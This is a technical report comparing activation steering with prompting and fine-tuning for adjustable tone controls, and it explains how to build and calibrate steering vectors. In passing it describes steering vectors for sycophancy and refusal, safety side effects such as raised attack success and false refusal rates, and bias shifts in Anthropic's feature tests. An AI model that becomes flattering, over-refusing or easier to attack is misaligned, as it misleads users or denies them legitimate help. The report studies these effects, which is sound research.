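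By mid-2026, a steering method had beaten prompting on AxBench's measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put that method through a wider test called SteerScope, which compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models. Of the 15 metrics, one measures the intended effect, eleven measure side effects, and three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

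Eleven metrics measure side effects. Six cover relevance and fluency, as in AxBench, along with general knowledge, math, language understanding and the ability to follow precise instructions. The other five cover safety and reliability: attack success rate, false refusal rate, truthfulness and two measures of social bias. For each metric, the researchers subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, reverse the sign if lower scores are better, and divide by the metric's range. They average the eleven results, so a combined side effect of 0.10 means that the model got worse by an average of a tenth of each metric's range.

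PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, with a combined side effect of 0.12. On the smaller model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11. On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects.

This is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's result. When Yang and colleagues applied AxBench's formula to English requests, PSR again beat prompting, raising the larger model's score by 1.18 compared with 1.03. But the formula includes only two of the eleven side effects and leaves out others that PSR caused. A model can write a fluent, relevant paragraph while getting worse at math, much as Auto Steer lowered exam accuracy in the tests by Sprejer and colleagues.

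The finding is only that no steering method beat prompting on both effect and side effects, and a provider might accept larger side effects to get a stronger effect. The answer could also depend on which side effects the provider cares about. Yang and colleagues tested this by drawing a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of the draws no rival beat prompting on both. When they drew weights that emphasized a few metrics heavily, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. So a provider that cares about only one or two side effects might occasionally find a better method than prompting.

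The combined figure is also a poor measure of safety. If the attack success rate rose by 33 percentage points and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would rise by only 0.03. Ranking the methods by false refusal rate gave an order that had little or even negative correlation with most of the other rankings. A provider therefore has to check both safety rates separately, whatever method it uses.

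### Fine-tuning and other languages

SteerScope's results are less favorable to fine-tuning than AxBench's. The table below shows results for the larger model, first on English requests and then on the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Concept and relevance scores run from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in AxBench's overall score remained in the other languages.

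| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Overall gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 86% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 83% |
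| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

PSR had a much stronger effect than LoRA for about the same loss of relevance. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA, although its results cover fewer concepts. On these tests, the best steering method had overtaken fine-tuning by late 2026. However, the fine-tuned models learned each concept from only 72 responses, so a company with thousands of good examples of its preferred style would probably get more out of fine-tuning than these figures suggest.

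In other languages, steering usually kept its intended effect but had larger side effects. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance in other languages than in English, and 9 of 13 lost more fluency. Difference of means kept 46% of its overall gain on that model, compared with 92% for LoRA and 100% for the tailored prompt. A provider that tests a slider only in English could easily miss these losses.

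All of these experiments used small models, and the results may not carry over to commercial ones. On AxBench, moving from the 2B to the 9B model raised the score at layer 20 by 0.34 for prompting and 0.25 for PSR, which cut PSR's lead from 0.14 to under 0.05. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but bigger models generally follow instructions better, so the comparison may well shift further toward prompting.

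### Steering only the start of the answer

Unlike a prompt, which is given before the answer begins, steering normally continues until the answer ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask whether it needs to continue that long. Their method, prefix steering, adds the vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops.

Within a single attention head, steering can have the same effect as an added instruction. Each head in an attention layer computes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose that the last word of a question has weight 3 and value 2, and that an added instruction would have weight 1 and value 6. Their combined weight is 4 and their average value is 3. If steering changes the last word's own weight to 4 and its value to 3, the head produces the same output as it would with the instruction. Zhu and Zhu prove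 that, under a mild condition, some steering vector can always do this for a given head and a given state of the model. The proof assumes that the rest of the model stays fixed. In their measurements, the match got worse as the state changed and as the prompt got longer, so the result is only an analogy for the whole model and does not prove that steering can replace a prompt.

The researchers tested steering on four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. They steered for safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a math problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept most of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less damage to exam or math scores. It worked even for the answer formats, where the steering ended long before the model finished reasoning and gave its final answer.

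Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models box their math answers by default, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that default. If they're right, steering is most useful where a model tends not to follow an instruction, which is usually not a problem with tone.

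However, the prompts were weak. Each was just a sentence or two, and the one for politeness was only "Respond politely and respectfully." The researchers tuned steering by trying nine layers and several strengths on 50 practice examples and choosing the best combination, but they didn't tune the prompts this way. A few rounds of rewriting the prompts might have closed some of the gap.

Prefix steering would also let users with different settings share the stored system prompt, because the software would add the vector after it. In each turn of the conversation, the software would add the vector once or a few times rather than at every token of the answer.

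### Does a number adjust more finely than words?

Like Goodfire, Yang and colleagues argue that steering, unlike prompting, allows gradual adjustment. They consider steering useful because users can make its effect very strong. Steering strength can take any value, but the benchmarks mostly don't show whether the output changes just as smoothly.

They report averages, which can rise smoothly even when individual answers don't. A mean concept score of 1 could mean that every answer shows the trait a little, or that half show it fully and the rest not at all. A person moving a slider sees one answer at a time, so the slider would feel like fine control only if individual answers changed gradually. The Auto Steer results, which clustered at the two ends of the scale, looked more like an unreliable switch. Zhu and Zhu counted only whether each answer showed the target behavior, so their results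 also can't show whether individual answers change gradually.

Prompting clearly gives finer control over some settings. A prompt can ask for exactly two sections or exactly three, but in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, one steering vector covered a whole type of instruction and could not represent the number. When they left out instructions of this kind, their best PSR version beat prompting on three of four models instead of one. That result is a fair comparison for traits that don't involve a number, but prompting is better for anything users want to count.

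Prompts also have degrees. A warmth slider could use a ladder of instructions like this one:

| Slider position | Sentence added to the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | Be strictly businesslike and leave out pleasantries. |
| −1 | Keep a fairly reserved tone. |
| 0 | (none) |
| +1 | Be a little warmer than usual. |
| +2 | Be very warm and encouraging throughout. |

None of the five studies tested such a ladder of prompts. Each used a single prompt strength but usually many steering strengths. The comparisons were therefore not a fair test of how finely prompting can control a model, though prompting still won most of them. Bo and colleagues' user study also had a prompting baseline, but it examined how people get on with the controls.

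SteerScope provides a limited, incidental test of whether rewording a prompt can adjust the strength of its effect. It used two prompts: one that a language model wrote for the concept, and a blunter fixed line telling the model it must include the concept even if that made no sense. On the larger model, switching to the fixed line strengthened the effect, raising the concept gain from 1.08 to 1.45 and the relevance loss from 0.04 to 0.51. On the smaller model, the same switch lowered the concept gain from 0.96 to 0.77, while the relevance loss still rose from 0.11 to 0.30. Stronger wording doesn't always have a stronger effect, so a provider offering a series of increasingly strong prompts would have to calibrate them for each model, just as it would a steering vector.

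On the larger model, PSR had nearly the same effect as the blunt line and lost less than half as much relevance. Trained steering may be the better choice at very strong settings, but the tailored prompt did little harm at moderate settings, so steering had little room to improve on it.

A fair test would give steering and prompting the same number of positions and the same questions. For each question, judges would compare the answers at neighboring positions and record whether the trait increased and by how much. They would also check for side effects at each position. If five prompt sentences produce five distinct levels of warmth in the right order, most users won't gain much from a hundred steering positions. If "a little warmer" and "very warm" produce similar answers, steering has a real advantage.

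A provider could also let users adjust the strength of fine-tuning by multiplying a LoRA add-on by a number before applying it. Yang and colleagues tested LoRA only at full strength, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Data, running costs and undoing a setting

Prompting needs no training examples. Steering and fine-tuning do, and they differ in how well they cope with few of them. With 24 examples per concept, Yang and colleagues measured these improvements in AxBench's overall score on the larger model:

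| Method | Gain with 24 examples |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt written for the concept (uses no examples) | 1.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.91 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.21 |
| LoRA | 0.09 |

LoRA's gain shrank the most. It had been 0.69 in the English part of the language test with all 144 examples. Difference of means kept more of its effect, but its effect was smaller to begin with.

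Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or under one cent for all 144. Checking the examples costs more. For SteerEval, trained annotators reviewed the data in pairs. PSR also needs a prompt that already works, and its personality tests started from 1,000 prompted answers per trait. A provider with such a prompt already has a control it could ship, so it should know what PSR would add before paying for the extra work.

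At present, a short instruction probably takes less compute to serve than a steering vector, though none of these studies measured compute per user. The instruction adds perhaps 20 tokens to each conversation. If the provider puts it at the end of the system prompt, users with different settings can still share the stored computation for everything before it. In the EasySteer timings, steering slowed generation more when it acted on every layer. PSR acts on every layer and also has to compute its token strengths.

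Only full fine-tuning takes too much storage to be practical for individual settings. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a steering vector is 4,096 numbers. A small LoRA like the one in SteerScope, which changes one matrix in each of four layers, has about 131,000. PSR needs two vectors per layer, so in a model with 42 layers it is larger than that LoRA, but all of these are tiny compared with a full copy of the model. A copy of a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 18 gigabytes, and three sliders with five positions each would need 125 copies, one for each combination, or more than two terabytes. Full fine-tuning makes sense for a behavior that many users share.

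Every method is reversible in principle, since the provider can stop adding the vector, delete the instruction from the prompt, unload the LoRA or restore the old weights. But after a user turns the warmth down, the model may continue in the same style because the earlier warm answers are still in its context. The prefix steering results make this more plausible, since they show that steering the start of an answer can influence text written long after the steering ends. To undo a setting, an interface may therefore have to start a new conversation or rewrite the old answers.

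Steering can also have the advantage of being hard to undo. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that text inserted by an attacker can override a prompt, and that further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A user can't override a steering vector with text in the same way. This would matter for a setting that a parent or an employer wants to keep in place, though it matters little for warmth.

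### Which method to try first

For most tone settings, a provider should start with a series of prompts, one for each level of the setting, and turn to steering if the prompts fail in testing. Steering is worth its extra cost only if, on the provider's own model, it produces better-ordered steps, a stronger effect or fewer side effects than prompting.

| What the control has to do | Try first | Reason |
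| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a broad trait in a few steps | Graded prompts | Strong effect, few side effects, no training data |
| Set an exact word, format or number | Prompting | Simple steering barely affects exact wording |
| Push a broad trait further than prompts can | Trained steering, such as PSR | Strong effect, but with larger side effects |
| Overcome a habit that survives instructions | Prompting plus steering | The combination raised compliance with formatting instructions |
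| Give many users the same lasting style | LoRA, given plenty of good examples | One training run serves everyone, and nobody needs a dial |
| Work through an ordinary API | Prompting | The developer can't reach the activations |

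## Making a steering vector for one trait

Suppose a provider wants a steering vector for formality because neighboring steps of its graded prompts produced much the same answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports computing each vector in less than five minutes on one GPU, and much later work starts from its method. Preparing the contrasting examples takes more care than the computation, because the vector captures every consistent difference between the two sides, intended or not.

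### Writing contrasting examples

The provider first has to define the trait, including what it should leave alone. "Formal" could mean full sentences without slang or contractions, with the same facts, warmth and length as the casual version. Each example then answers one question in both styles:

| Question | Formal | Casual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does the library open? | The library opens at nine. | Library's open from nine, yeah. |
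| Can I freeze this soup? | Yes, this soup freezes well. | Yep, this soup freezes great. |

Panickssery and colleagues used a more compact format in their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They made two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the opposite answer, so the copies differ by a single token. They made vectors for seven behaviors this way, including sycophancy and refusal.

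This format can mislead when the trait is a matter of style. One question in their data asks whether the model consents to using more slang. It belongs to the set for corrigibility, so a vector made from such questions would make the model more willing to accept changes without making it write casually. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting vectors on four open-weight models and similarly found that largely separate directions controlled the appetite for risk a model reported and what it did in a risk-taking task. The examples for a tone slider should therefore be formal and casual writing, not answers to questions about formality.

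People or a language model can write the examples, and realistic examples aren't always better. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited a small Qwen model that kept repeating itself when doing math. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to activation steering. Astra had built its steering direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, which worked much better than using Qwen's real answers. This is probably because two short texts can differ in almost nothing but repetition, while two real answers differ in many ways.

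*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a forerunner of CAA, took the difference between a model's activations on just two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise.

### Recording, averaging and subtracting

Next, software runs every example through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer and at chosen token positions. CAA uses the answer letter, where the two copies differ. AxBench's version averages over all the tokens of the response, as *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Averaging probably suits formality better because formality doesn't depend on any single word.

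Write *h<sub>i</sub>*⁺ for the saved activations of the formal answer in pair *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>*⁻ for those of the casual one. With *N* pairs, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here is the calculation with three pairs and a residual stream of only two numbers:

| Pair | Formal | Casual | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 6) | (2, 1) | (3, 5) |
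| 2 | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (3, 6) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Average | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the formality direction in the example at the start of this report. No single pair gives exactly this direction, but the accidental differences between pairs cancel in the average.

The last row also shows that subtracting the two group averages gives the same vector, so the examples don't need to come in pairs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares 48 examples of each concept with the same 64 negative examples. Reusing the negatives saves work, but the examples are no longer matched for topic and length.

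The choice of negatives also affects what the slider's ends mean. Subtracting casual answers from formal ones gives a vector that runs from casual to formal. Subtracting the model's ordinary answers gives a vector from ordinary to formal, and moving backward along it won't necessarily produce casual writing. A provider could then make a second vector for casual writing and switch vectors at the slider's zero point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work that did this for the five standard personality dimensions, using ten vectors, one for each pole.

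### Choosing a layer and reading the answers

A steering vector may have little effect at one layer and work well a few layers higher. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of two Llama 2 models, adding and subtracting each layer's vector on 50 questions they had not used to make it. The vectors worked best at or near layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

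They also plotted the activations of the two groups. Because of the format, the points always separated by answer letter, A or B. They separated by behavior only from about a third of the way up the model, and for refusal this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. Researchers can use such a plot, which takes very little compute, to rule out layers or a whole set of examples before generating any text. If the desired answer were always A, though, the groups would appear to separate perfectly by behavior at every layer, and the vector would mostly represent the letter.

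The next check is on open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated these from 1 to 10 for each behavior, and for all seven behaviors the ratings rose when the researchers added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. Anyone relying on the multiple-choice test alone would have discarded the sycophancy vector, even though it worked in open-ended answers. On that test, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability that the 13B model gave the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

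To test a formality vector, the provider would use ordinary requests that weren't used to make it, and have people or a judge model rate the answers for formality, length, warmth and accuracy. It should set aside a final group of requests until it has chosen the layer. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 questions for which they then reported the multiple-choice effects, which probably inflates those results a little.

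### When the vector captures something else

Suppose the formal examples are also longer than the casual ones. In the two-number model, let length be the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to formality, and let the extra length add (2, −1.5) to every difference. The average difference is now (5, 2.5) instead of (3, 4). Its component along formality is still 5, but it also has a component of 2.5 along length, so each step toward formality is also half a step toward longer answers. More examples of the same kind won't help, because averaging removes only differences that vary from pair to pair. The provider has to write short formal answers and long casual ones until the two groups match in length.

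A difference in topic causes the same problem. If the formal examples come from legal letters and the casual ones from chats about football, the slider will partly control how much the model writes about law.

Some of the unwanted content is unrelated to the examples' subject. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, did the subtraction on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations, which let them see what the difference contained. Features that are active in many kinds of text tended to dominate it, although they had little to do with the trait. Features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of every text contributed little to the intended effect and often left odd artifacts in the output. They removed the start-marker features and any feature active more than 1%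 of the time, kept the strongest of the rest, and computed a vector to produce that mixture. On average, this vector beat plain CAA on both models they tested. But on the larger model, plain CAA did better for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories, so the filter may also remove content that is useful for steering toward a broad trait.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for the same traits while the model plays different characters, and finds that both the vectors and their effects differ. If a developer's system prompt turns the assistant into a pirate or a strict tutor, a formality vector made with the default assistant may work less well. The provider can instead record activations under the system prompts it expects developers to use.

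Two recent methods help people inspect a finished vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small autoencoder on a collection of steering vectors, which splits each one into a weighted sum of shared parts that people can try to interpret. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) turns a vector into text, and a judge model tries to pick the matching concept from a list. As a control, the researchers gave the judge texts made from a different vector. For one group of AxBench concepts, the judge named that other vector's concept 97% of the time, so it was evidently relying on the texts. If the texts for a formality vector are about contracts, the examples used to make the vector should be checked again.

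### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a text is formal. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is a direction, so it can serve as a steering vector, but the weights are learned to tell formal texts from informal ones, whereas difference of means measures how their activations differ on average.

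Suppose two formal texts have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two casual ones have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The difference of means is (2, 0). The first number alone can't classify the texts, because one formal and one casual text both have a 3 there. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for both formal texts and 0 for both casual ones, so a probe would learn weights like (1, −1). But steering with these weights also lowers the second number, even though its average is the same in both groups.

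Probes are more useful for deciding where to steer. Panickssery and colleagues report that Li and colleagues, in earlier work on truthfulness, used probes to choose which attention heads to change and then moved the activations along the difference of means. A probe is also worth training if the provider wants a meter showing how formal the current answer is.

### Labeled features

If someone has trained a sparse autoencoder on the model, the provider can search its feature labels for "formal language" and use that feature's direction. This requires no examples, which is useful for a catalog of hundreds of traits. But the labels are usually based on the text that activates a feature, so they may not describe how the feature affects the output.

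*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in a Gemma model, one that detects something in the input and another that changes the output. The first, at layer 8, responds to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on a story, and turning it up further produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, at layer 22, promotes the word "hair", and at a suitable strength it led to a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

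To tell such features apart, the researchers list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favors. They run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience," with and without the feature turned up, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here *p* is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions, *r* is its rank and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature turned up minus *P* without it. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. A cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. Most features in the first half of the model had scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third.

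Dropping low-scoring features made steering much better on AxBench. Some of that gain may come from easier targets, because each AxBench concept belongs to a feature and is dropped along with it. A provider that needs a formality control can't skip formality. The score also relies on a short list of tokens, which works for "hair" but less well for a style that depends partly on avoiding certain words. For tone, a provider can use the score to screen candidates, but still has to steer with each remaining one and read the results.

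Ranking features by how well their activity correlates with the trait doesn't solve this either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds across several tasks and steering methods that the top-ranked features are not the best choice. Features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, probably because a large autoencoder often splits one concept into several features. "Formal" might be split into features for business letters, academic prose and polite requests, and a slider attached only to the first would make every answer sound like a business letter.

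### Single neurons

Even the autoencoder may be unnecessary. Between the attention layers, a transformer has layers of neurons, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Anyone with the model's weights can look up that vector and use it as a steering vector.

Researchers long avoided single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Its automated description doesn't mention the name because it covers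 only when the neuron is active. Two weeks earlier, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire had reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with neurons' output vectors and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. No step needed labeled examples or further training.

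This makes neurons an easy first option for anyone who runs an open-weight model, but the sign of the vector matters. The John neuron promotes "John" when its activity is negative, so a slider that added its stored vector without reversing the sign would push the model away from "John". A model that has a neuron for a name also may not have one for formality, in which case the provider would have to combine several neurons or go back to writing examples.

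### Training a vector on preferences

The methods so far find a direction and hope that it changes the output as intended. A provider can also train the vector directly on its effect. RePS, the trained method in SteerEval, comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It needs pairs of answers to the same request, here a formal answer *y<sub>f</sub>* and an ordinary answer *y<sub>o</sub>*. With the vector switched on, the software computes

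$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_f|}\log p(y_f) - \frac{1}{|y_o|}\log p(y_o)$$

and adjusts the vector to make Δ larger. The probabilities are those that the steered model assigns to each answer. Dividing by the number of tokens, |*y*|, stops an answer from losing merely because it is long. The weight β is at least 1 and increases when the unsteered model finds the formal answer much less likely than the ordinary one, so training concentrates on answers the model wouldn't have written by itself.

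An older method, BiPO, also trains on such pairs but measures progress relative to the unsteered model, which limits how far the vector shifts the model's behavior. Wu and colleagues dropped this comparison because, they argue, steering often aims at answers the original model would hardly ever give, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

RePS also varies the steering strength at random during training. This matters for a slider because a trained vector that works at one strength may do something unrelated at another. Hewitt, for example, trained a single direction that did a different task at each of four strengths. Sampling many strengths in training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

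For the negative side, RePS trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer after the software has removed the trait from the activations. In the earlier example, *h* = (2, 1) has a formality reading of 2 along (0.6, 0.8). Removing that component gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. If the reading is negative to begin with, the software leaves the activations unchanged. This trains the vector to remove formality, which isn't the same as making the answer casual. BiPO trains both directions symmetrically, so in that respect it suits a two-ended slider better. With RePS, a provider would probably want a second vector for casual writing.

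It is unclear whether training is worth the effort for formality. Hewitt says that trained vectors generally steer better and damage the text less than difference-of-means vectors, but in SteerEval training had almost no effect on the results for broad traits. The training pairs can also produce a difference-of-means vector, so it makes sense to try that first and train only if the steered answers aren't good enough.

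### Letting users name the trait

So far, the provider has decided which traits get a slider. If users are to define their own, software has to make the vectors in the provider's place. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated making a vector from a trait's description. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the procedure needs only a description in plain language. The software elicits answers with and without the trait, records the activations and takes the difference of means, much as Ramp's Steer later did with pairs of sentences. It can't determine whether a user who asks for "professional" means formal, cautious or brief, and nobody checks the examples for length or topic unless the provider adds that step.

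This still means generating and processing a set of examples for each new trait. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a second network to skip that work. A network that produces the settings of another is called a hypernetwork, and theirs started as a copy of the main model with some of the later layers removed. It works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork reads the user's request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax".
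2. At each of its layers, it also reads the main model's activations on the question that the user has asked.
3. A small final network turns the result into a steering vector.
4. The software adds this vector to the main model's residual stream, and the main model answers.

During training, the software compared the main model's predictions with a target answer and adjusted only the hypernetwork. The training data covered about 16,000 requests. Performance on unseen requests kept improving with more data, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data. With all the data, the hypernetwork's vectors for unseen requests performed better than vectors trained specifically for those requests with ReFT-r1, the best steering method in AxBench. Prompting still performed better than the hypernetwork.

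Step 2 matters for a slider because the hypernetwork takes the question as input. "Formal" therefore gets a new vector every time the user asks something, and the provider can't test one fixed vector in advance and save it. Sun and colleagues also built a version that uses only the request and produces a single reusable vector. On the smaller model, this version scored 0.37 on unseen requests, compared with 0.61 for the full version. The training requests came from automatic labels of autoencoder features, which may not resemble what people would type into a settings box.

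When a user types "more formal, please" for a hypernetwork, those words are also a prompt, so the provider should first try putting them in the system prompt.

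## Setting the range of the control

A finished formality vector has no scale, so the provider has to decide how far the slider can push the model in each direction, which strength each position stands for, and where the slider starts. Strengths chosen for another model won't help much. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) scaled all their vectors to length 1 but still tried strengths of 1 to 8 on Llama models and 10 to 80 on Qwen models. The provider therefore has to run the same requests at many strengths and measure the effect of each.

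### From strength to slider position

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, chose steering settings for 36 writing preferences on two small models. They first tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75, then searched around it in steps of 0.1.

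The two-stage search is efficient, but average quality is a poor basis for the limit. Four answers that score 95 and one that scores 10 average 78, so a setting that ruins one answer in five would pass. The share of unbroken answers is a better measure.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* gives a rule for each end of the range. The upper limit is the strength with the highest trait score before perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) rises by 50% or a text-quality score falls by 25%. The lower limit is the smallest strength that shifts the trait by a statistically significant amount, which prevents slider positions that do nothing. Within these limits, scores for the three traits in the published sweep rose steadily with strength. But those scores came from the model's short descriptions of itself in reply to a personality questionnaire.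 The risk-taking tests by Kocielnik and colleagues showed that self-reports and behavior can respond differently to steering, so a provider should score ordinary answers instead.

The table shows invented results for a formality control, tested at each strength on 200 ordinary requests and a set of exam questions.

| Strength (invented data) | Formality (0–100) | Unbroken answers | Exam accuracy |
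| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −9 | 12 | 93% | 76% |
| −6 | 20 | 98% | 79% |
| −3 | 37 | 99% | 80% |
| 0 | 45 | 99% | 80% |
| +3 | 50 | 99% | 80% |
| +6 | 66 | 98% | 79% |
| +9 | 81 | 97% | 78% |
| +12 | 86 | 90% | 71% |
| +15 | 74 | 62% | 49% |

Before looking at the results, the provider decides that at least 95% of answers must be unbroken and that accuracy may fall by at most 2 points. Strengths from −6 to +9 pass. A second sweep in steps of 1 puts the limits at −7 and +10, and the provider sets the slider's range one step inside them, from −6 to +9. Without limits set in advance, the provider might choose +12, because formality is still rising there. Formality falls at +15 because broken text isn't formal, so a slider that went this far would make answers less formal near its end.

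The next step is to assign strengths to positions. Suppose the slider has two steps in each direction. If the provider spaces them evenly by strength, +1 means 4.5 and +2 means 9. Reading between the rows of the table, formality would go from 45 to about 58 and then to 81, so the second step would be nearly twice as big as the first. Spacing the positions by measured effect avoids this:

| Slider position (invented data) | Target formality | Strength |
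| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 20 | −6 |
| −1 | 32.5 | −3.8 |
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| +1 | 63 | +5.4 |
| +2 | 81 | +9 |

The strengths for −1 and +1 are estimates, so the provider has to test those two positions before release. It should also test all five positions on new requests, because it used the old ones to choose the limits.

Zero is the safest default. The provider knows the unsteered model best, and any other default would steer people who never touch the slider.

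Exam questions don't reveal every kind of damage that steering can cause. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) steered models as they summarized texts and found that high strengths consistently caused repetition and made-up facts. A provider whose users summarize documents would therefore have to check the summaries against the originals. Moderate steering combined with a prompt gave the best trade-off, which suggests keeping the slider's range narrow and using an instruction to produce part of the effect.

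A range that works for one kind of request can also fail for another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, then had two models write emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, but tweet style became stronger. On the short questions, formal and informal tone were among the ten easiest traits to steer on both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten hardest.

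### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early sweep on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 of the features that Templeton and colleagues had found, most of them related to social bias or politics. They steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that "sweet spot". To their surprise, the sweet spot was the same for all 29 features. A test of medical questions gave a similar result.

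Inside the sweet spot, the features often did what their labels suggested. Moving the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised that share by 3.9. A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 points, which users would not expect from a slider marked "neutral". A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%.

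*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how this last feature changed the text. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote only "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At strength 12, it talked about elementary school teachers. Strength 5 is inside the sweet spot, so exam accuracy did not reveal the shift to "she".

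Some features were more useful. Turning the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature up to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions.

Durmus also reports a small test of graded prompts, with five instructions for each topic that ran from one political extreme to the other. The "strongly anti-abortion" prompt produced 68% anti-abortion answers, fewer than the 83% from the "generally anti-abortion" prompt. Changing the abortion prompt also moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. These results are another reason to calibrate graded prompts, although opinions on abortion may behave differently from tone.

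The study was limited because it used only multiple-choice questions and applied steering to the user's question as well as to the answer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), written at about the same time, reported similar observations about steering in practice.

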